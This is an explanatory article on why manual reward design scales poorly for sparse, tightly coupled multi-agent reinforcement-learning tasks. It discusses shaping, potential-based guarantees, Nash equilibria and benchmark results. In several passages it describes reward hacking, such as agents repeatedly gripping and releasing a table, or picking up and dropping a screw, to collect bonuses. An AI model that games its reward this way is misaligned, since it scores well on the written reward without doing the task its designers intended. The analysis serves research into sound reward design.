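# Why manual reward design does not scale to sparse, high-dimensional multi-agent coordination tasks

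## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A person usually writes the rule that sets the rewards, and researchers call this work reward design or reward engineering. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once. In its cooperative form, the agents share a task, such as winning a battle in a video game, and often the only obvious thing to reward is a joint success that seldom happens. Designers then add rewards by hand for intermediate steps. Several researchers hold that this work becomes unmanageable as teams grow and their members depend on one another in more ways, especially when the task is high-dimensional, meaning that it takes very many numbers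 to describe the situation and every agent's actions.

### Rewards, returns and shaping

Suppose two warehouse robots have to carry a table to a marked spot. Neither can lift it alone, so they must lift opposite ends at the same time. A subtask's coupling is the number of agents that must act together for it to count as complete, so lifting this table has a coupling of two.

It is easiest to begin with one of the robots. At every time step the warehouse is in some state (where the robots and the table are, whether each gripper is open), and the robot chooses an action, such as moving forward or closing its gripper. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses: a mapping from what it has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. The reward function then gives it a number, r. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum

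G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for setting the table down after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

The people who run the warehouse judge success by whether the table ends up on the spot. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues call such a measure the true task performance metric (here, the task metric) and distinguish it from the reward function used in training, though the two can be the same. They quote the standard textbook advice that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved and let the agent work out how. Designers seldom follow this advice in practice, because a task metric is often just 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and agents have trouble learning from that.

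A reward of this kind is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that all unsuccessful attempts have the same total reward. Robots that wander off to opposite corners earn 0, and so do robots that grip the table, lift it, carry it across the floor and drop it just short of the mark. The reward does not rank the second attempt above the first, so the search has no direction until the robots happen to succeed. Even after a success, there is the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each action and each agent contributed to the outcome. A successful attempt may contain several hundred actions, most of them irrelevant.

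A dense reward, by contrast, gives informative numbers at many steps. The usual way to get one is shaping, which adds a term F to the original reward R. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, write it as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the state that follows. Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, describes a benchmark that shows both parts. In SMAX, a combat game modelled on StarCraft, the task reward is 1 when the team eliminates every enemy with at least one ally still alive, so its average over many games is simply the win rate. The built-in shaping adds reward whenever the enemies lose health. Urgun trains on both and judges the result by the win rate alone.

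Shaping can go wrong in simple ways. Suppose the designer gives a robot a reward of 0.1 each time it grips the table. In an episode of 200 steps, with γ = 0.99, a robot that grips and releases the table every two steps collects a return of about 4.4. A robot that grips once and helps to set the table down at step 100 collects less than 0.5. Training will favour the first robot's behaviour because it earns the higher return. Scoring highly on the written reward without doing what the designer wanted is called reward hacking. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of shaping, does not change which policies are optimal, but most shaping in use consists of plain bonuses for events and carries no such guarantee, as Urgun and Gungor (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*.

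### From one agent to a team

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard model of a cooperative task, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step, the task is in a state s and every agent i simultaneously chooses an action aᵢ. These actions form the joint action **a**, which, with the state, determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may leave out most of the state, and the team receives one reward, R(s, **a**). An agent's policy can depend only on its own past observations and actions. In the warehouse, robot A's camera may show its own end of the table but not whether robot B has a firm grip on the other end.

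Partial observation itself makes such tasks hard. For a finite task that a single agent observes in full, an algorithm can compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the task. The Dec-POMDP version is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. These are worst-case results, and practical methods accept suboptimal policies. Still, even when a paper blames reward design for a failure, the team may have failed to learn for reasons that have little to do with the reward.

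In Amato's model, all agents learn from one team reward. Abboud and Gal use a more general model in which each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. Each Rᵢ still depends on the joint action, so robot A's reward can depend on what robot B does. With separate rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for everyone, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

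The difference matters a good deal for shaping. Urgun and Gungor give agent i, in a team of n, the training reward

rᵢ = (task reward) / n + (shaping for agent i)

Suppose the team receives a reward of 1 for moving the table to the spot, split equally between the two robots, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for lifting it off the floor. The designer can give the whole bonus to robot A or 0.1 to each robot, and the team's total is the same. If the algorithm learns only from that total, the designer's choice has no effect on what the robots learn. The choice does change the signal for an algorithm that keeps the rewards separate. When robot A gets the whole bonus, robot B receives nothing for its half of the lift until the table reaches the spot.

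*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) adds that a designer can sum separate rewards into a team reward but cannot recover them from the total alone. A designer who has only a team reward can split it evenly, which brings back the fully cooperative setting, or use extra knowledge about which agent did what.

Independent learners are one of two kinds of learning algorithm that recur in experiments on this subject. Each runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Because the other agents are also learning, that environment keeps changing from each agent's point of view, a problem known as non-stationarity.

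Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) likewise gives each agent a policy that uses only local observations, but it adds a centralised critic during training. The critic is a network that estimates future return from information about the whole team, and its estimates make the policy updates less noisy. After training, the agents act without the critic.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines MAPPO in this way and tests it alongside IPPO, its independent counterpart, whose value estimates use only local information. PPO is a widely used single-agent algorithm that limits how far one update can move a policy. In the experiments by Yu, Velu and colleagues, all agents share one reward. Urgun and Gungor modify MAPPO so that each agent keeps its own reward and the critic has a separate output for each agent. Without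 this change, the division of a bonus among agents could not affect learning.

### Five premises

The claim that manual reward design does not scale is really an argument with several steps:

1. Joint success alone is too rare an event for agents to learn from.
2. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, and these can alter the task.
3. The added rewards must divide credit among the agents according to how the agents depend on one another.
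4. Those dependencies multiply as the team grows.
5. People find rewards that work by costly trial and error, and the result carries over badly to a changed task.

Urgun and Gungor come close to stating premises 1 to 3 explicitly. They write that success requires a long sequence of interdependent actions by several agents, which the agents rarely discover early in training. Intermediate rewards help, but a designer may reward an event that doesn't contribute to the task, or reward only one of the agents that caused an event. Abboud and Gal add a constraint from game theory, saying that a good shaping reward must both encourage coordination and preserve the Nash equilibria of the original task.

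There is a compact way of writing down what "depend on one another" means in premises 3 and 4. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents the team reward as a sum over groups of agents,

r(s, **a**) = Σ r_G(s, **a**_G)

where **a**_G stands for the actions of the agents in group G, and r_G is a reward that the team obtains only if all the members of G cooperate. For the two robots there are three possible terms: something A can earn alone, something B can earn alone, and the table, which belongs to the pair. A third robot brings the number of possible groups to seven. The formula allows for all of these terms without requiring them, and in a real warehouse most could well be zero. Premise 4 is therefore partly an empirical matter: it depends on how many of the possible dependencies a given task contains, and on whether the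 designer needs a separate reward for each.

Premise 5 is about the people who design rewards. Booth and colleagues describe how experts usually try a reward function, train the agent, look at the task metric, and adjust the function by hand until the agent both learns quickly and does well. On the second half of the premise, Urgun argues that a bonus that works in one setting may produce unintended behaviour in another, and that reward design becomes "a recurring engineering cost" for teams that must operate in varying environments with varying members.

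The premises can fail separately. If the agents succeed often enough by chance, intermediate rewards are unnecessary and the remaining steps of the argument don't apply. Premise 3 fails if the learning algorithm can assign credit without help. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language-model agents from a single collective reward, gathers earlier results of this sort. On StarCraft benchmarks, independent PPO, with one network shared by all agents and trained only on the team reward, matched methods designed specifically to assign credit. In a game of hide-and-seek, agents trained on a team reward developed a division of labour that nobody had specified.

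The results from Yu and colleagues support the same conclusion. On most of the StarCraft maps they tested, IPPO and MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX, which combines separate value estimates for each agent into an estimate for the team. On the map with the largest team, 27 units against 30, the median win rates were 93.8% for one version of MAPPO, 69.5% for IPPO and 39.1% for QMIX. The extra information in MAPPO's centralised critic seems to have helped on that map, while QMIX had the lowest win rate of the three despite dividing value among the agents.

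This is good evidence against a strong reading of premise 3, but much weaker evidence against premises 1 and 2. In the football experiments in the same paper, for example, the agents shared a single reward, but it was the sum of dense rewards for individual players, and someone still had to write those intermediate rewards. Sharing the total meant that the designer didn't have to decide which players to reward.

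### The strong form of the claim

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) makes the boldest version of the claim. In their view, reward design is manageable for a single agent but "intractable" for several, and the manual approach is "approaching obsolescence". The table in the warehouse comes from their opening scene, in which robots assemble furniture. The engineer has to decide how much to reward picking up a screw, how heavily to penalise collisions, and how to share the credit when two robots lift a tabletop together. After weeks of tuning, the robots learn to collect reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw. The scene is invented, and Su and colleagues call it simplified.

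They name four difficulties that teams add to ordinary reward design:

- Credit assignment becomes combinatorially harder with the number of agents.
- A reward tuned to the present behaviour of an agent's teammates may fail once the teammates have learned something new.
- The space of joint states and actions grows exponentially, so designers can hardly picture the effect of a reward, let alone debug it.
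- Individual and collective incentives can diverge.

The last of these arises only when the agents have separate interests or a designer gives them separate rewards, because under a shared reward whatever raises the total raises it for everyone. Su and colleagues put one supporting point too strongly when they write that in a cooperative game "a team reward provides no gradient for individual improvement", meaning no direction in which a single agent could adjust its policy to do better. Amato reports a contrary result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust each policy in the direction that raises expected return. If all agents learn at the same time from the shared reward, their separate updates add up to the update a single central learner would make, and the process converges to a local optimum. That optimum may be a poor one, and a reward the team never reaches gives no agent a direction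 for improvement. But the second problem is the rarity described in premise 1, which would also affect a lone robot.

*The End of Reward Engineering* is a position paper that argues from the literature that language models should write rewards from a description in ordinary words. It proposes five experiments to test this, none of which had been run when it was published. One would compare rewards written by language models with rewards written by experts, and count the human hours that went into each. Another would keep a single description fixed while the number of agents, the obstacles and the goals change. A third would change the team or the objective midway through training, and another would ask 60 people to predict and diagnose behaviour from reward code or from a plain description.

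The fourth experiment bears most directly on the claim. It would train teams of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 agents and record the length of the reward code, the number of adjustable parameters and the design time for each additional agent. Su and colleagues expect the effort for hand-written rewards to grow as "O(n) or worse", meaning at least in proportion to the number of agents. That is a surprisingly mild prediction given the word "intractable". If effort grew in proportion, a team of 50 would need 25 times as much design work as a pair. That would be too much for many projects, but engineers often accept effort that grows in proportion. The strong form of the claim requires effort to grow faster than that, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would establish this.

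### Three meanings of "does not scale"

The claim that manual reward design does not scale can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The claim may be about human hours. On this reading, a designer can get a working reward for a large team, but the time it takes grows too fast. The relevant data are records of how long people spent and how many versions they went through. The fourth proposed experiment would measure this as design time per additional agent.

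They may mean that the quality of the result declines as the team grows, so that even the best reward a person can write, however long they work on it, yields worse and worse performance on the task metric. Showing this requires comparing the hand-written reward with something better on the same task and with the same learning algorithm. Otherwise the algorithm might be causing the decline, since it can also perform worse with more agents. Su and colleagues plan for this by running each kind of reward with three different algorithms.

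They may instead mean that a reward does not transfer to new settings. A reward that works for two robots and one table may fail with three robots, or in a warehouse with a pillar in the middle. Urgun tests for this by fixing a reward program and using it to train new policies from scratch in settings that were not available during its design. Since no trained behaviour carries over, the outcome reflects the reward rather than an old policy's skill.

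Design hours, performance and transfer to new settings can easily vary separately. A bonus of 0.1 for every robot holding the table takes the same line of code for two robots or twenty, so the hours hardly grow. But it might work worse for twenty if they crowd round one end of the table and collect their bonuses there. A reward that took months to write might work unchanged in a hundred warehouses. Poor transfer does add hours, because each new setting then needs another round of tuning, and Urgun is concerned with this repeated tuning. Su and colleagues include measures of all three in their proposed experiments, but the word "intractable" does not distinguish between them.

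## Why joint success is often too rare to find by chance

The first premise is that a team that earns a reward only for joint success will succeed too seldom to learn from it. Suppose that an untrained robot, acting more or less at random, does the right thing at any given step with probability 0.05. For the warehouse table, the right thing would be to grip one end and lift. If n robots must all do the right thing at the same step, and each acts independently of the others, the probability of a joint success is

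P = 0.05ⁿ

and the average wait for the first one is 1/P, or 20ⁿ steps. One robot waits 20 steps on average, two wait 400, three wait 8,000 and five wait 3.2 million.

At one step a second, real robots would need 37 days to take 3.2 million steps. Simulators can be much faster. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a simulator for the online strategy game Generals.io that plays up to 42.8 million turns of random moves per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, five robots would succeed about 13 times a second, but ten would need nearly three days for one success, and fifteen would need about 24,000 years. Learning also takes many successes, and a physical simulation of robots would run far more slowly than a board game.

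### What the calculation assumes

Robots in the same warehouse seldom act independently. If both start beside the table or react to the same signal, they will tend to be in the right place together, and the wait will be shorter than 400 steps. In the extreme case, where each robot does the right thing exactly when the other does, the wait is only 20 steps. If the robots get in each other's way, the wait will be longer than 400 steps.

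Learning can also raise each robot's probability of doing its part. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.2 for each of five robots, the average wait for joint success falls from 3.2 million steps to 3,125. This fourfold improvement in each robot shortens the wait about a thousandfold, which is a good reason to add rewards that teach the robots their separate parts.

Most tasks also require more than one correct joint action. Suppose two robots must lift a table, carry it and set it down, and each stage requires one joint action that has a 1 in 400 chance of occurring at each step. If the table stays where it is after a mistake, the three stages take 1,200 steps on average. If any mistake sends the robots back to the start, they need three successes in a row, which takes about 64 million steps on average. Real tasks fall somewhere between these two cases, so how much progress a mistake erases can matter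 as much as the number of robots.

Longer tasks also make credit assignment harder once a success has happened. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2022) points out that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with task length.

### Coupling and the rover domain

The exponent in the formula is the task's coupling, which can be much smaller than the team size. Suppose ten robots wander at random and any five of them can lift a heavy crate. There are 252 possible groups of five, and with the same 0.05 chance per robot, the average wait drops from 3.2 million steps for a team of only five to about 15,700. Spare agents make joint success more frequent, so a large team doesn't by itself make rewards rare.

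A standard test of coupling is the rover domain, which dates from 2004. Simulated rovers drive around a plane looking for points of interest, and a point counts only if a required number of rovers, called the coupling factor, observe it at the same time. With a coupling factor of five, four rovers at a point earn no reward. In the strictest version, the team receives its score only at the end of the episode.

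Even an easier version of the task is difficult. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) used one in which each rover also receives a small reward of its own for coming within range of a point. A rover out of range of every point still receives zero. A standard algorithm learned more slowly and scored lower with these rewards than with the denser guidance rewards that the paper proposes.

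### Exploration bonuses for teams

One remedy for rare rewards is to keep the task reward unchanged and add an exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, for reaching unfamiliar situations. This works fairly well for single agents. In a team, however, rovers that each seek what is new to them may all search the same places, and nothing directs five of them to meet at one point.

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, propose a bonus meant to fix this. The computation has four steps:

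1. A fixed random network compresses each rover's observation into four numbers. Together, these numbers describe the whole team.
2. For each rover, the algorithm makes a second description, in which that rover's previous observation takes the place of its current one.
3. It counts how many of the rover's remembered observations lie close to the current one (n₁) and how many lie close to the substitute (n₂), using a distance set by the team descriptions. The raw score is ψ(n₁ + 1) − ψ(n₂ + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves roughly like a logarithm.
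4. It flips the sign of the score, smooths it so that it is always positive, and caps it at 5.

Aydeniz and colleagues say the bonus rewards a rover for observations that fit what its teammates are doing. The change of sign in step 4 appears to reverse this, because the bonus is then larger when the rover's new observation has few close neighbours in memory. So it is a little unclear what the bonus rewards, though the experiments can still show whether it helps.

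Aydeniz and colleagues trained rovers with MAPPO in 50-step episodes and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They compared the new bonus with a bonus for individual novelty. The easier setting had two points of interest, and teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers faced coupling factors of 3, 4 and 5, so every team had twice as many rovers as a point required. Rovers with the individual bonus did moderately well, and those with the new bonus did better. The harder setting had one distant point and a coupling factor equal to the team size, which ranged from 3 to 6, so every rover was needed. The reward for an episode was then either 0 or 1. Rovers with the individual bonus failed, while those with the new bonus reached high rewards.

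The failures support premise 1, because these rovers had the team reward and some help with exploring, and still didn't find the joint success. The evidence for the new bonus is less clear, because the bonus is multiplied by the value of a point of interest whenever a rover comes within range of it, and this signals to the rover that the place matters. The published formulas include this multiplier for the new bonus and for its mixture with the individual bonus, but not for the individual bonus alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the multiplier, which is in effect a hand-written intermediate reward.

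### Standard benchmarks with the intermediate rewards removed

Many team benchmarks come with dense rewards, so researchers make sparse versions by removing them. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025), for example, describes removing every reward from a set of robot-control tasks except a large one for meeting the success condition. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (2022) similarly changed a navigation task so that two or four agents were rewarded only when all of them were close to their assigned landmarks at once. Standard cooperative algorithms did worse with this change alone.

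*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) directly compares QMIX trained on four StarCraft maps with the usual dense reward and with all the shaping terms removed. Each run lasted about 2 million steps, and the figures are averages over three seeds. The last column gives the win rates of programs written by a coding agent (a language model that writes and tests software). The agent wrote them after reading the game's source code, in which only the sparse reward remained.

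| Map | QMIX, dense reward | QMIX, sparse reward | Written program, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 69.8% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 94.8% | 0% | 55.7% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 6.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Corridor | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only the first two maps give much evidence about the reward's effect, since QMIX hardly ever won on the other two even with dense rewards. On the first two, the win rate fell to zero with sparse rewards. However, two million steps is a short run by current standards, and longer training might have produced some wins. The written programs show that a player that understands the rules can win most of the battles without intermediate rewards, but wins are rare for a learner that starts from random actions and knows nothing about the game.

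Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that shaping helps far more in some tasks than in others. They used QMIX with five seeds and added potential-based shaping built from five hand-designed measurements, with weights set by a small language model. In Level-Based Foraging, where several agents must often load the same piece of food together, success rose from 0.1% to 95.9%. One of the measurements tracked how ready the agents were to load together. Success rose from 74.4% to 86.7% in Simple Spread, where agents must cover a set of landmarks, and from 98.8% to 99.9% in a StarCraft battle of three Marines against three.

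The last two tasks probably needed little help because their ordinary rewards are already dense. Simple Spread usually rewards agents for being near the landmarks, and the standard StarCraft reward gives credit for more than the final victory. Foraging is therefore the only real test of premise 1 among the three tasks, and the premise holds there.

In football, the obvious sparse reward is for scoring a goal. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such rewards "extremely sparse" and reports that an algorithm that draws on a memory of earlier episodes raised the average win rate by 28% over its competitors. This comparison changes only the algorithm, so it cannot show how much a dense reward would have helped. It does show that teams can learn something from goals alone, and that some algorithms learn much more from them than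 others. In the cooking game Overcooked, however, teams that learned from the task reward alone ended with returns of zero.

### Learning from attempts that fail

An algorithm can also learn from more than its reward. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward with a goal, which in a StarCraft-like battle is to bring the enemies' total health to zero. If a team loses but brings that total down to 60, the algorithm treats 60 as though it had been the goal and learns which observations and actions tend to lead there. Every lost battle therefore provides training data, and the algorithm uses what it learns about the goals it has reached to choose actions for the one it hasn't.

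Nimonkar and colleagues compared this method with IPPO and MAPPO, which received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. On four of the five classic maps, only the goal-reaching method won any battles. On the easiest map, three Marines against three, its win rate was about three times MAPPO's, and IPPO never won. On one of the other maps, it won 60% of battles after 5 million steps. Its units had tried several distinct strategies there by 2 million steps, before their first win.

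MASER and LAGMA, two other methods in that comparison, were designed for sparse rewards but almost never won. This may be because their original papers used "sparse" for a reward that still gave points for each enemy killed and deducted points when allies lost health. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also took its sparse StarCraft setting from MASER. Killing one enemy is far easier than winning the battle, so results under that kind of reward are weak evidence of whether a team can learn from victory alone.

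The goal-reaching results are a serious objection to premise 1 as a general statement. On the same maps, and with the same information about who won, one kind of algorithm learned nothing and another learned to win. The designer no longer has to decide how many points each attack is worth, but still has to choose a quantity to track. Here that quantity was total enemy health, which falls a little with every successful attack, much as the usual dense reward rises.

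### The objection from self-play

Another objection is that sparse rewards are sufficient if training runs long enough. The Generals.io agent is probably the best recent example. In the game, each player commands an army on a grid, sees only the cells near their own territory, and wins by capturing the opponent's base, called the general. Straka and colleagues trained one network to play both sides. The winner of a game received +1 and the loser −1, with no intermediate rewards and no human games to imitate. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent was superhuman. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

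A smaller experiment in the same paper compared four runs that learned from the result alone with four that also received potential-based shaping, which tracked each side's share of soldiers and land. After 24 hours, the shaped runs led by about 150 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and won 75% of games against the others. After 48 hours, they led by about 90 points and won 65% of games. By then the lead had vanished in two of the four matched pairs but was still 152 and 219 points in the other two. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage to narrow further with more training, which is plausible, but the experiment had only four pairs and stopped at 48 hours.

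So shaping gave a head start in this game, but an agent could become superhuman without it. Unlike most cooperative tasks, this game allows self-play against an opponent exactly as good as the learner. Every finished game has a winner and a loser, so the network wins half the time however badly it plays, and training can compare the winning side's actions with the losing side's. Wins stay just as frequent as the network improves, because its opponent improves too.

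A cooperative task with no opponent offers nothing like this. With the probabilities used above, 1,000 attempts at the five-robot lift, each 200 steps long, have only about a 6% chance of including at least one success. If none succeeds, the learner receives zero reward for every attempt. The StarCraft maps do have an opponent, but it is a fixed program that beats a random team nearly every time, so the learner starts in much the same position.

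Even self-play needed a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets gradually harder. On a full-size board the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained network "rarely stumbles onto capturing the opponent's base". Games between two such networks could run to the limit of 2,048 turns, and both sides then received a reward of 0. Straka and colleagues therefore started the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28. The network moved up a stage when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. The reward stayed sparse throughout, but people had designed the curriculum to make early success likely.

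Curricula can work for cooperative tasks too. A designer could start the two warehouse robots with their grippers already around the table, and later start them further away. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) automates the choice of practice tasks for teams. It also notes that agents in a larger area have a harder time reaching any positive reward. But a curriculum requires a simulator that can start the task from an easier position.

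The Generals.io result also leaves the cooperative question open because the published agent only played one against one, although the simulator supports two-against-two games in which teammates share the result. In self-play between equal teams, each team would win often, but each member would still have to work out what it had contributed. Designers sometimes keep intermediate rewards even when wins are frequent, as OpenAI did with its system for the team game Dota 2, which learned by self-play but still used dense rewards written by hand.

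### Which tasks the premise fits

Premise 1 applies best where agents are tightly coupled, few are spare, mistakes undo earlier progress, and the difficulty is fixed from the outset. The rover task with a single distant point is the clearest case, and foraging and the harder StarCraft battles come close. The premise applies poorly to contests between equals, tasks that a designer can start near the finish, and many short single-agent tasks. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, found that in a set of grid mazes, PPO did as well with a reward only for reaching the goal as with small penalties for wasted steps and collisions.

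Joint success can also stay rare after the agents have learned their separate parts. Osman and colleagues tested this with Connector, a puzzle in which each agent must trace a path across a grid from its own start to its own target without crossing another agent's path. Each agent earns 1 for connecting and loses 0.03 for every step before that, so the reward is fairly dense, but the team wins only if every agent connects. They trained IPPO for 80 million steps on each grid, using larger grids for larger teams. It won about 91% of games with 3 agents, 39.3% with 10 and 0.6% with 23. A goal-reaching method that received no reward won 46.2% with 10 agents and 10.7% with 23.

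Each agent's success rate appears to fall less sharply than the team's win rate. If the agents connected independently, these win rates for IPPO would correspond to each agent connecting about 97% of the time in the team of 3, 91% in the team of 10 and 80% in the team of 23. These percentages are only a rough guide, because one agent's path can block another's. Still, if each agent in a team of 23 connects only 80% of the time, all of them will almost never connect at once.

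## What shaping rewards can and cannot guarantee for a team

Premise 2 is that designers add intermediate rewards because joint success is rare, and that these rewards can change the task. The robot that collects reward by gripping and releasing the table is a simple example. One form of shaping provably prevents such exploits. The proof also applies to teams, but it doesn't establish which of several stable outcomes the agents will learn.

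### Potential-based shaping

The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ must be the discount factor the agent learns with. For the gripping robot, let Φ be 0.1 while it holds the table and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Gripping gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Letting go one step later gives −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099, so the two cancel exactly. With a plain bonus of 0.1 per grip, the same loop of gripping and letting go yielded about 4.4 over an episode.

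Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal for a single agent. The shortest proof adds up the shaping along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except the very first term, a pattern that mathematicians call a telescoping sum. If G is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is

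G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

In tasks that end, every final state must also have a potential of zero. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends on the final state. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 2 whenever the table is in the air, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Robots that are still holding the table up at the end keep 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 2, or about 0.73. Robots that set it down on the marked spot at the last step earn only about 0.37, all of it from the task reward. Giving final states a potential of zero fixes this because the last step then cancels whatever shaping reward the robots have accumulated.

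Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary without further knowledge of the task, because any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies. Other changes can be harmless for a known task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve that task's optimal policies.

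### From optimal policies to Nash equilibria

With several agents, shaping should preserve the set of Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the telescoping sum to one agent at a time. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes agent i's return by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever agent i does, so a policy change that didn't improve that return before shaping doesn't improve it afterwards. The same is true for every other agent, so the set of equilibria is unchanged. Each agent can have its own potential, and some can have none.

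In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove this differently and add the converse. If the shaping is not potential-based, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. To show this, they build a game in which one player chooses between a direct route and a detour, and nobody else's actions matter. Suppose the task itself gives a reward of 0.1 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, while the shaping gives 0.2 more in total along the detour. The direct route is better in the original game, but with shaping the detour is better by 0.1.

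So "necessary" means that any other shaping formula would corrupt some game, but perhaps not the designer's. The same bonus would do no harm if the task gave a reward of 0.3 for the direct route. This matters for premise 2 because the theorem shows only that plain bonuses may corrupt the task, although it is sometimes taken to show that they do.

The guarantee also requires each agent's potential to depend on the state alone and not on what the other agents do, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* This condition is easy to break in a team. If a designer rewards one agent when another does well, the theorem no longer applies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. If the designer gives each player the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.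 Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be good engineering, but wants designers to report it as a change to the problem.

### The lifting game

Preserving the equilibria is only useful if the agents end up in a good one. Suppose that the two warehouse robots stand at opposite ends of the table and each must choose, once and at the same moment, whether to lift or wait. They share the following payoff:

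| | Robot B lifts | Robot B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A lifts** | 10 | −5 |
| **Robot A waits** | −5 | 2 |

Both lifting (payoff 10) and both waiting (payoff 2) are Nash equilibria, because the payoff would fall to −5 if either agent switched alone. Getting learners to settle on the best of a fixed set of equilibria is the problem of equilibrium selection, which *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) describes as a major challenge for game theory and multi-agent learning.

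Which equilibrium the robots learn depends on what each expects of the other. If robot B lifts with probability p, then robot A expects 10p − 5(1 − p) from lifting and −5p + 2(1 − p) from waiting. Lifting is better when

15p − 5 > 2 − 7p, that is, when p > 7/22 ≈ 0.32

Two robots that start by choosing at random between the two actions each lift half the time, so each soon learns that lifting has the higher expected payoff. But in the full task, a robot must first reach the table and grip it. If untrained robots manage this only one time in twenty, the expected payoff is −4.25 for lifting and 1.65 for waiting. Each robot then learns to wait, which makes waiting even better for the other.

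Potential-based shaping cannot help here. The game has one starting state and ends after one step, and final states have a potential of zero, so shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every cell of the table. A starting potential of −3, for example, adds 3 to all four payoffs, giving 13, −2, −2 and 5. The differences between cells don't change, so lifting still has the higher expected payoff only when p exceeds 7/22.

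A plain bonus can remove the bad equilibrium, which the potential cannot do. With a bonus of 8 for lifting, whatever its partner does, robot A gets 18 for lifting and −5 for waiting when B lifts, and 3 for lifting and 2 for waiting when B waits. Lifting is better in both cases, and the same holds for B. A bonus of b lowers the threshold to (7 − b)/22, so a bonus of 4 lowers it to about 0.14, and any bonus above 7 makes lifting better regardless of the partner.

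However, the bonus solves the coordination problem by cancelling the task reward's penalty for lifting alone. If robot B's gripper breaks, robot A will still lift, because it earns 3 for lifting and 2 for waiting. Under the original payoffs, the team then gets −5 instead of the 2 it would get if robot A waited.

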